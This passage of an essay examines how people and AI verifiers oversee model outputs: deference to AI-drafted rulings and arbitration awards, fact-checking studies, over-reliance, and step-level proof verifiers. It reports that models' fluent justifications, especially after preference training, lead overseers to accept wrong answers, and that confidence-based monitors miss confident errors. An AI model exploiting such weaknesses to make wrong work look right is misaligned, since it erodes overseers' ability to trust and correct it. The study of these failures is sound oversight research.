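If the courts' reasons for deference mostly don't apply to AI, overseers could stop deferring altogether. Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal court judge, explores this possibility for trial judges who use AI. Appeal courts would decide everything again, including findings of fact, rulings on what evidence to admit, and damages.

Schlegel gives several reasons to question why courts would ever "give deference to a bot." A human judge can explain a decision, while even an AI system's developers may not know how it reached an output. The system's training data may contain old biases, and an appeal court can't normally inspect that data. The usual grounds for deference, such as the trial judge's chance to observe the witnesses, may also not apply if an AI system weighed the evidence.

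The opacity of AI systems is the weakest of these reasons. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, answers a similar worry by saying that nobody sees the reasoning in a judge's head either, and that trial judges often write no opinion. Courts also defer most to findings about which witnesses to believe, which judges are least able to explain. The point about witnesses is much stronger, because if an AI system decided whom to believe from a transcript, the judge's presence in the courtroom adds nothing to the finding. But this supports fresh review only of findings that AI made, not of those the judge made and AI just helped to write up.

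The main objection, which Schlegel also raises, is that appeal courts would have more work and cases would take longer. The burden would grow as more judges used AI. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, offers other judges a framework for drafting with generative AI while keeping their own independent judgment, and appeal courts would have to review from scratch every decision written that way. The rule would also give judges a reason to hide their use of AI, and Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell if the decision contained no obvious hallucinations. The objection about workload also applies outside the courts, because an overseer who redoes all of a model's work saves no time by using the model.

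Some of the worst mistakes so far could have been caught without redoing the legal analysis. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained nonexistent allegations, made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Someone could have found all of these by comparing the rulings with the case files and the cited decisions.

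In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* (April 2026), a Quebec court took a narrower approach than Schlegel's. A provider of adult accommodation had claimed about C$1.2 million in back payments. An arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties had chosen instead of going to court, dismissed the claim because it missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the arbitrator's decision. The court annulled the decision because the invented sources were central to the reasoning and the arbitrator had not verified them, which in effect handed the decision to the AI.

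According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the same court held that an arbitrator's mistake of law was not a ground for annulling the decision, and that the deadline was valid anyway. So the court did not overturn the arbitrator's legal conclusion, but it annulled the decision because of citations that anyone could have looked up. This is nearly the reverse of what an American appeal court does, though courts generally review arbitration more narrowly than trials. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the decision could have stood if the false sources had been a minor part of it.

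### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Fresh review gives the model's answer no weight, and deferential review gives it nearly all the weight. Philosophers debate a similar choice about how to treat someone who knows more than you do, and Lange applies that debate to AI. On one view, called preemptionism, a reliable AI system's answer should replace your own reasons for belief. On the total-evidence view, the answer is a strong reason that you add to your own.

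The case for replacement rests on the AI system's track record. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, an official gets 70% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. An official who always adopts the model's answer will be right 90% of the time, while one who decides every question afresh will be right only 70% of the time. When the two disagree, the model is right about 79% of the time, so an official who sometimes overrules it on a hunch will do worse than one who never does.

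But some of people's reasons are better than others. Suppose the official has looked up one answer in the police records, a method that is right 98% of the time. If the model disagrees, the official is right about 84% of the time and should overrule it. Someone who let the model's answer replace every other reason would usually be wrong in these cases. Combining the evidence works better than replacement whenever people can tell their strong reasons from their weak ones, so the track-record argument is most persuasive when they can't.

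Lange raises three objections to replacement, and thinks AI makes each of them worse:

- The AI system may not know something that the user knows. Because it is usually right, users may assume it has already taken everything into account. The official, for example, might know that a bypass opened in the same year as the cameras.
- People who always defer find it hard to notice when an authority has gone wrong, especially if AI also selects what they read.
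- A doctor who drops a reasoned diagnosis in favor of an unexplained AI verdict ends up with no reasons at all.

The worry about unexplained verdicts applies more to a program that labels X-rays than to a current language model, which can write out reasons for its answer. Those reasons may not have produced the answer, but a doctor can still check them against the patient's symptoms.

Lange proposes deferring to a proven AI system unless the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has evidence the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as a total-evidence view, but in practice it is close to replacement, with a list of exceptions that a preemptionist could probably mostly accept. It also resembles the clear-error standard, since the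 first answer stands until the reviewer finds a good enough reason to reject it. One large difference is that Lange would extend this deference only to systems with demonstrated accuracy and continuing checks, and thinks few current systems qualify.

None of these conditions depends on whether the answer is a factual claim or an inference. If a model reasons better than its overseer about some subject, fresh review of its inferences will make the final answers worse, as it did for the official who was right 70% of the time.

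### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers arbitration, already has to decide what a person should check in an AI system's work. In November 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, such as one over who pays for a late delivery. Both sides must agree to use it. The Association trained the system on its own past construction decisions and on examples labeled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

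A human arbitrator makes the final decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes who checks what along the way:

| What the AI system writes | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | The parties |
| A timeline and summaries of the whole case | The parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
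| Analyses of the key issues | The human arbitrator |
| A draft award | The human arbitrator |

This comes close to dividing scrutiny between facts and inferences. The parties, who know the project best, check whether the system has summarized their documents correctly, and the arbitrator checks what it concluded from them. Each side has a motive to correct a summary that hurts its case, but less motive to correct one that helps it. The parties also confirm only that the system has described their evidence correctly, not that the evidence is true.

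The American Arbitration Association has described the human arbitrator's role in several ways. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, says the arbitrator validates every output for "logic, fairness, and legal soundness" and corrects any deficiencies. McCormack, then the Association's president, told The Verge in February 2026 that the human makes sure an award contains no hallucinations. The Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, from June 2026, lists considering the record, evaluating the arguments and applying the law among the things a good arbitrator does.

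The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) let the arbitrator "approve, edit, or rewrite any part of the draft award" but set no standard of review. An arbitrator could follow the rules either by treating the draft as a suggestion and working through every exhibit or by changing only what looks clearly wrong.

The arbitrator has little reason to defer to the AI system on the ground that it had better access to the evidence. The rules confine both of them to what the parties submitted, so the arbitrator can read everything the system used. McCormack said the Association does not have its AI agents judge from a video call whether a witness is lying. The draft award also cites the record, so the arbitrator can easily check its factual claims one at a time.

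Time is shorter, because drafting and human review must both be finished within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The American Arbitration Association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It published the same figures in October 2025, before the system took its first case. The figures don't measure whether the awards are right. When McCormack spoke to The Verge, the system had one case. On the Association's podcast *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, recorded before the launch, McCormack said that if users someday wanted to "unplug the human," the Association could consider it.

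Suppose the draft gives the wrong delivery date and the arbitrator doesn't open the delivery note. The parties can't object, because they never see the draft. Once the arbitrator has signed the award, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Unless the wrong date counts as a clerical error, it will stand, along with any conclusions based on it.

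## How well people and models check factual claims

An arbitrator can easily catch a wrong date in a draft by checking the delivery note. Many factual claims have no such document to check against, so the overseer has to find evidence and decide what it shows. Researchers have measured how often people and AI models do this correctly, and whether they do better when they work together.

### How a model checks a fact

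Most automated fact-checkers identify the claims, gather evidence and give a verdict, a routine that *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces to early work in the field. The verifier that Jain and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind, which they call an AI rater, takes each sentence through five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
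3. Select the most useful quotations.
4. Judge each claim against the quotations and explain why.
5. Combine the judgments. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

In the researchers' sample output, the rater splits a sentence about strawberries into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant share of a person's daily need. It finds that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg, and it rates both claims accurate. But it also quotes a passage that puts the amount generally between 5 and 50 mg per 100 grams. At the bottom of that range, 100 grams would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well be right, but the rater doesn't address the conflict in its explanation. Even to check this sentence, the rater had to choose between sources and decide what "significant" means.

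Fact-checkers split answers into separate claims because one false detail is easy to miss among correct ones, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains. Models now do this splitting fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, examined 120 passages that a model had split and found problems in 11, mostly minor ones such as a slight change of meaning. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only one of 410 extracted claims misstated the original answer, though 13 others made no sense out of context. A claim such as "it opened in 1998" can't be checked without knowing what "it" refers to. Studies still disagree about whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate, according to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*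 (2026), partly because a mistake about one claim can carry through to the verdict on the whole answer.

Searching can cause bigger problems. Many checkers read only the short snippets search engines return, which may be enough to check a date of birth but not a claim about a body of research. *DeepFact* describes a checker that summarizes whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. On claims from AI-written research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than an established checker that relies on snippets. On some topics, the web has few good sources. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) warns that people who want to mislead chatbots target these "data voids."

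Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, and Jain and colleagues made sure that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. But a genuine quotation may come from an unreliable page or have little to do with the claim.

Small error rates also add up in the last step. If the rater judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will call a sentence with four true claims accurate only about 81% of the time.

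### People and the AI rater, apart and together

Jain and colleagues tested their AI rater on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched that label 87.7% of the time. The 475 people recruited online averaged 75.1%. Several of them rated each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. These models are old, so the exact scores matter less now than how people used the AI's help.

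The researchers then combined the AI rater with human raters. They ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI rater's confidence. If the confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

This routing by confidence sent 280 sentences to people, whose majority verdict was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. However, a range of other cutoffs also beat using the AI alone.

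Routing by confidence can't catch mistakes that the AI rater makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the rater made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that weren't sent to people. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### Quotations, reasoning and verdicts

The AI rater might still help people with the sentences it found hard, even though it did worse on them than people did. To find out, Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of recruits, including some who had taken part in the first experiment, and formed ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. Three of the groups show the pattern on the 280 hard sentences:

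| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did even better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they lost most of that gain by accepting its wrong verdicts. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's wrong answer when one would have rejected it, or answered correctly, without the model's help.

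People also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence score. Seeing the verdict alone also lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers think that quotations without a conclusion make people think for themselves. The quotations may also be sound when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right page and misread it. In the strawberry example, someone who saw only the quotations would have to deal with the conflicting figures. Someone who saw the full output would first read a tidy explanation that used one of those figures and a verdict of "Accurate," and might never reach the quotations below.

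AI explanations are also easy to believe. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that invented facts in a language model's output sound as fluent and confident as true ones, and that people short of time or attention may accept an answer without checking it.

People over-relied on the AI even though Jain and colleagues warned them several times that its output could be misleading. In a further experiment, the researchers offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus helped unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

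The table also suggests that accepting the AI's verdicts without checking them would beat all three arrangements once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. This assumes that people would respond to the AI's output in the same way on easier sentences. With better raters, the threshold would be higher.

### What practice changed

For the final combination, Jain and colleagues had 264 people rate the hard sentences using search results and quotations. Their majority verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But everyone who had taken part before could join this experiment, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

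A later round of experiments makes that more likely. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the hard sentences to unaided people gave an accuracy of 90.3%, and giving those people quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Showing individuals the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

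Practiced raters can probably find good evidence on their own, so the AI's search results add little, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between rounds, which would look the same as raters improving. Either way, an overseer who finds that a form of help works for new staff would need to test it again once those staff have experience.

### Checking a model that is usually right

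Chatbot users normally see an answer before they check it, and they expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies under these conditions, telling participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed, then answered again after questioning OpenAI's GPT-3.5, their only source of information. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four.

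Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time.

Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading them made no significant difference overall, though these participants were right more often when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that second comparison, so it needs repeating.

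They also read 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, or used the replies to work out the answer. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is wrong but consistent.

The second study gave people internet access and much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions each, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and an argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

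People without the suggestions were right 74% of the time and people with them 73%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

On average, the research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the research helped somewhat. Later participants earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, and they also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

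Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. In one question, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both translations begin with the same words for "At the funeral, I," so confirming those words gives no reason to prefer either. Yet GPT-4's suggestions included looking them up. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a non-expert's research.

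Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web, without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people in the main study. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own 75%, though ten people are too few to be sure. Many of the questions also required legal or medical reasoning, so the study tested more than the ability to look things up.

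### Experts as fact-checkers

Even experts can be unreliable fact-checkers in their own fields. For *DeepFact*, specialists with PhD-level training checked AI-written research reports on questions they had proposed in their fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others and told the specialists that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists got only 60.8% of the test claims right. Four in five of these claims contained planted errors, so most of their mistakes were probably missed errors. Some of the planted errors were errors of reasoning, such as swapping cause and effect, which can be harder to spot than a wrong number.

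The specialists did much better as referees. Whenever an AI checker disagreed with the recorded verdict on a claim, it had to give its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds of this with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%.

This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which the AI's reasoning and verdicts misled people. But the specialists had an opposing verdict to compare with the AI's, and the disagreement showed them which claims to recheck. They also had several chances to correct themselves, so the AI's evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

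### A wider range of questions

Routing by confidence worked much less well on more varied tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and to 420 people. The questions ranged from short factual ones to graduate-level science, and some asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

On one set of short factual questions, GPT-5-mini was right 98.3% of the time and the people's majority answer 81.7%. On harder factual questions that required a web search, the figures were 86.7% and 69.4%. The researchers left the first set out of the routing experiment because the model had little room to improve. On the remaining questions, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best way of combining them scored 69.3%. The combination got only about four more answers right out of 952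 than GPT-5-mini alone, which could easily be chance.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so routing exactly those questions to people would have given about 78% accuracy. But the model's confidence was not reliable enough to identify them. On the tests of suspicious behavior, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

On the questions that called for web searches, people got 12 right that the model got wrong. All 12 were simple, such as naming the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model was better at questions that required linking several facts. So people could still help check claims that they could settle with a single search, but the overseer would need to know which claims to send them.

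Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

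The researchers call this over-reliance, but on average people did no worse with the suggestions than without them, even when the model was wrong. The suggestions mostly failed to help people catch the model's mistakes. The test used only 122 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### How often current chatbots get facts wrong

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NPR reported on a test in which researchers asked seven chatbots questions that real voters ask about how and when to vote (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). According to a summary of the NPR story (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*), 13.9% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

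Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its developer interface for part of the test. The researchers replied that they had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar.

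Other tests give quite different rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer can fail that test because of one wrong detail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time when reporters asked about them. Researchers at States United, an American pro-democracy group, were more positive about accuracy, but found that chatbots often gave incomplete answers and failed to direct voters to official sources.

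Voting rules are an especially hard subject because they differ between states and often between counties, and can change between elections, as ISD notes. A chatbot that relies on last year's page may get a deadline wrong even if it copies the page accurately.

### Accepting factual claims by default

The best evidence for accepting a model's factual claims by default comes from Recchia and colleagues' two studies, in which people who checked answers would have done at least as well by accepting every one. An organization could spend a lot of money on human fact-checking and end up with answers that are no more accurate.

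But accepting everything in those studies still left a quarter of the answers wrong. It looked good only in comparison with people who were no better at finding the mistakes. The researchers also knew how often the model was right, because they had chosen the questions. A voter who asks a chatbot about a deadline can't know whether it gets one in ten such answers wrong or one in three.

The Google DeepMind results support a narrower kind of deference, to a separate verifier rather than to the model that wrote the claims. The AI rater searched the web for evidence about another model's sentences, and the researchers had measured its accuracy. An overseer with a similar verifier could reasonably accept most of its verdicts while having people check a random sample of the confident ones, since more than half of the rater's mistakes were in confident verdicts.

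Most people in these experiments also had a harder task than many overseers have. They had to work out where to look and which sources to trust, while a voter can open the state's election website and the official in the speed-camera example can open the police records. None of the experiments measured how well people do when they only have to compare a claim with a known, reliable source. People would probably do much better at that, and each comparison takes little time. If it takes a minute and 5.9% of answers about voting could mislead someone, a voter would need about 17 minutes, on average, to catch one misleading answer. That is well worth doing to avoid missing a registration deadline, but probably not to learn which film Catherine Deneuve produced first.

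## How well people and models check inferences

A voter who doubts a registration deadline can look it up, but an official who doubts that speed cameras caused a fall in crashes has to judge whether that conclusion follows from the crash counts. Police records show how many crashes happened but not why the number fell.

### What an inference rests on

To check an inference, an overseer needs the premises, the step from them to the conclusion, and any unstated assumption the step requires. In the speed-camera memo, the premises are the two crash counts, 48 and 36, and the conclusion is that the cameras caused the fall. That conclusion follows only if the town would have had about 48 crashes again without the cameras, an assumption that is not stated in the memo.

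Once someone writes that assumption down, the step is easy to accept. The only remaining doubt is about the assumption, which the official can test by checking earlier years' police records to see whether 48 was unusually high.

So checking an inference often means checking facts that the answer left out. The memo doesn't refer to the earlier records, so an overseer who looks up every number in it will have no reason to open them unless someone notices that they matter.

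### A measure of whether justifications help

Models usually explain their answers or show their working, which should make mistakes easier to find. To test this, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well these justifications help a reader tell whether an answer is right.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time without catching a single mistake. The researchers therefore compared two verdicts on each answer, one from the question and answer alone and one with the justification as well. This sorts the answers into four groups, as in this invented example with 100 answers:

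| The model's answer | Verdict from the answer alone | Number of answers | Right verdicts with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 76, so v₁ = 0.95 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 6, so v₂ = 0.60 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 4, so v₃ = 0.80 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 5 | 1, so v₄ = 0.20 |

The balanced score gives each group equal weight:

v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) = ¼ (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.20) ≈ 0.64

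The rater in this example is right about 87 of the 100 answers. A rater who accepts everything is right about 90, but gets a balanced score of ¼ (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The drawback of the balanced score is that the five answers in the last row count as much as the 80 in the first, so a few answers can change the score a lot.

### What 19 students did with justifications

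Zhu and colleagues also studied how people use justifications. They recruited 19 university students, who first had to pass a test of the same kind of checking. Each student judged 16 answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Half came with the model's justification, and half of all 16 were wrong. The students had at most four minutes for each verdict, couldn't use scratch paper or a calculator, and earned more for accurate verdicts.

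The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, which is weak evidence that justifications do harm. But there is no sign that they helped either, even though they contained all the working. The students could probably solve many of the problems themselves, and doing so seems to have worked about as well as reading the model's argument.

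Three small AI models judged the same answers. When they had to reply immediately, they were right 55% of the time when shown only the answer and 85% when also shown the justification. When they could reason first, those figures rose to 85% and 91%. Justifications seem most useful to a checker who hasn't worked out the answer independently. But that checker also depends most on the justification openly stating its weak points.

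### Justifications from more accurate models

In larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the three small models as raters. Seven other models answered 200 questions from each of five tests. The more accurate models' justifications were no easier to check, and were often harder. On grade-school arithmetic problems, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time and had a balanced score of 0.80. DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time but scored 0.57.

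These arithmetic scores are shaky because DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight questions wrong, and those eight determine half its score. It made about three mistakes on the harder mathematics test. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the stronger models, had the best balanced score on that test and was right 90% of the time.

The factual tests provide better evidence because even the strong models made dozens of mistakes on them. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 33 wrong answers. Raters rejected some of these when they saw only the answer, but after reading the justification, they still rejected just 27.5% of the ones they had initially rejected. For OLMo 2, a much weaker model, they still rejected 84%. Reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications apparently led raters to stop rejecting most of the wrong answers they had initially caught.

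The raters could reason before replying when they saw only the answer, but not when they saw the justification, which may have made them easier to persuade. This procedure was the same for every model, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3's mistakes were harder to catch than OLMo 2's. That may be because strong models mostly fail on hard questions, where a mistake is difficult to see whatever justification the model gives. Either way, an overseer who switches to a more accurate model will have fewer mistakes to find but may catch a smaller share of them.

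### What preference training does to wrong answers

Developers often train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns to write more like the one raters preferred. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through this training on four tests. For each model and test, they looked separately at wrong answers that raters had first accepted and those they had first rejected.

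In 14 of those 16 comparisons, raters became worse at recognizing wrong answers after the models underwent preference training. On the arithmetic problems, for example, Tulu's justifications led raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, but that fell to 60% after preference training. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing removes cues that reveal mistakes.

The balanced score nevertheless rose in six of the eight combinations of model and test, because raters got better at recognizing right answers. Preference training seems to have made the justifications more convincing whether or not the answer was right. This helps someone who mainly worries about discarding right answers, but it makes an overseer less able to stop wrong ones.

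### Different remedies for mathematics and facts

Zhu and colleagues tried to make justifications easier to check by rewriting them without changing the answers. They first changed only the style, by numbering the steps, making the wording more formal or cutting repetition. Then they tried two methods that added information:

- Comparison: a model compares the justification with several other answers to the same question, then rewrites it to point out possible errors.
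- Fact-checking: a model lists the claims in the justification, a stronger model judges each one, and the rewritten version carries a visible note beside any claim that the stronger model found false or could not verify.

| Rewriting method | Change in balanced score, mathematics | Change in balanced score, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
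| Fact-checking by a stronger model | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Comparison helped in every mathematics test but not reliably on factual questions. The researchers' explanation is that calculations and deductions can be checked for consistency, while each claim in a factual justification has to be verified from outside. On a test built around common misconceptions, comparison made mistakes harder to catch. Of the wrong answers from Tulu that they had first accepted, raters caught 42% before the rewriting and only about 20% after it. A model that has absorbed a misconception will probably repeat it in every attempt, so its other answers agree with the wrong one, whereas calculation errors are more likely to differ between attempts.

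The researchers also tried rewriting only a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain. This worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

The fact-checking result slightly overstates how well the method works, because the raters read verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than the ones that wrote the answers. People given a similar list of verdicts might follow the wrong ones too, as they did in the Google DeepMind experiments. Still, the two successful methods suggest that overseers should use a different kind of check for each kind of statement, regardless of how much effort each deserves. For the camera memo, an official could ask for several independent explanations of the fall in crashes. One might mention that the year with 48 crashes was unusually bad, but more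 explanations would not reveal that the true count was 38.

### Checking a solution step by step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4. A teacher who marks only the final answer will reward a method that usually fails. AI developers have the same problem, and some train verifiers to judge each step, which they call process supervision.

The best-known early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labeled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to math problems, and the researchers trained a verifier on the labels. When the verifier chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers.

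Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to automate them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step. If the completions often reach the right final answer, the step gets a high score. This can't work for a proof, because the conclusion is known from the start and only the reasoning that leads to it is in question.

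Verifiers of this kind also tend to produce only a score, which, as *SymDiag* (2026) points out, doesn't identify the rule a step broke. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI's Nat McAleese and colleagues instead trained a model to write criticisms of computer code. On naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's criticisms to people's 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. A written criticism can be wrong, but it gives the overseer something specific to check.

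### Step-level verifiers in 2026

The verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested in 2024 often accepted bad inferences. Today's models are much better, but they still make many mistakes on difficult proofs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested four commercial models on 200 proofs, half of which contained an error. They got their labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language:

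1. A Claude model wrote each proof in matching steps, one version in English and one in Lean's language, without seeing whether Lean accepted them.
2. Lean found the first formal step that failed.
3. A second model decided whether the failure was a mathematical error or just a badly written line of code, and the researchers kept only the mathematical errors.

The most common error was an unjustified assumption, the same fault as in the camera memo.

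Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labeled every step correctly in 72–80% of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If the labels used to score them are right, an overseer who took a vote of all four models would still miss all of these errors.

Some of the labels are probably wrong. When another model reviewed a sample of steps labeled as having one of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, it judged 43% of them sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think many of these were correct steps whose Lean version had failed for technical reasons. A separate set of olympiad proofs, graded by people, is a more reliable test. The four models scored 81–85% on it, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Newer models may do better, but a verifier at that level would misjudge about one proof in six if good and bad proofs were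 equally common.

The researchers also trained a small open model on their Lean labels. Its accuracy on the 200 proofs rose from 48% to 75%, about the same as the commercial models. Training it on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues instead gave 60%. But when the Lean-trained model chose among 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, its choice was correct only 36% of the time, compared with 32% for choosing at random.

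Training the same small model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check solutions. Its success rate at solving problems rose from 30% to 47.5%, but its accuracy as a verifier stayed at 48% on the 200 proofs and fell on the other tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that is good at a subject will be a good verifier, and have to measure its checking separately.

### When a program checks every step

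Mathematicians can avoid relying on fallible verifiers by writing the whole proof in Lean, which checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier results. This solves the problem, described in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), that no mathematician can personally check every result that others produce.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took expert knowledge and a lot of time. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. Inferences used to be the hardest part of a mathematical proof to check, but it is becoming safe to leave that work to a machine.

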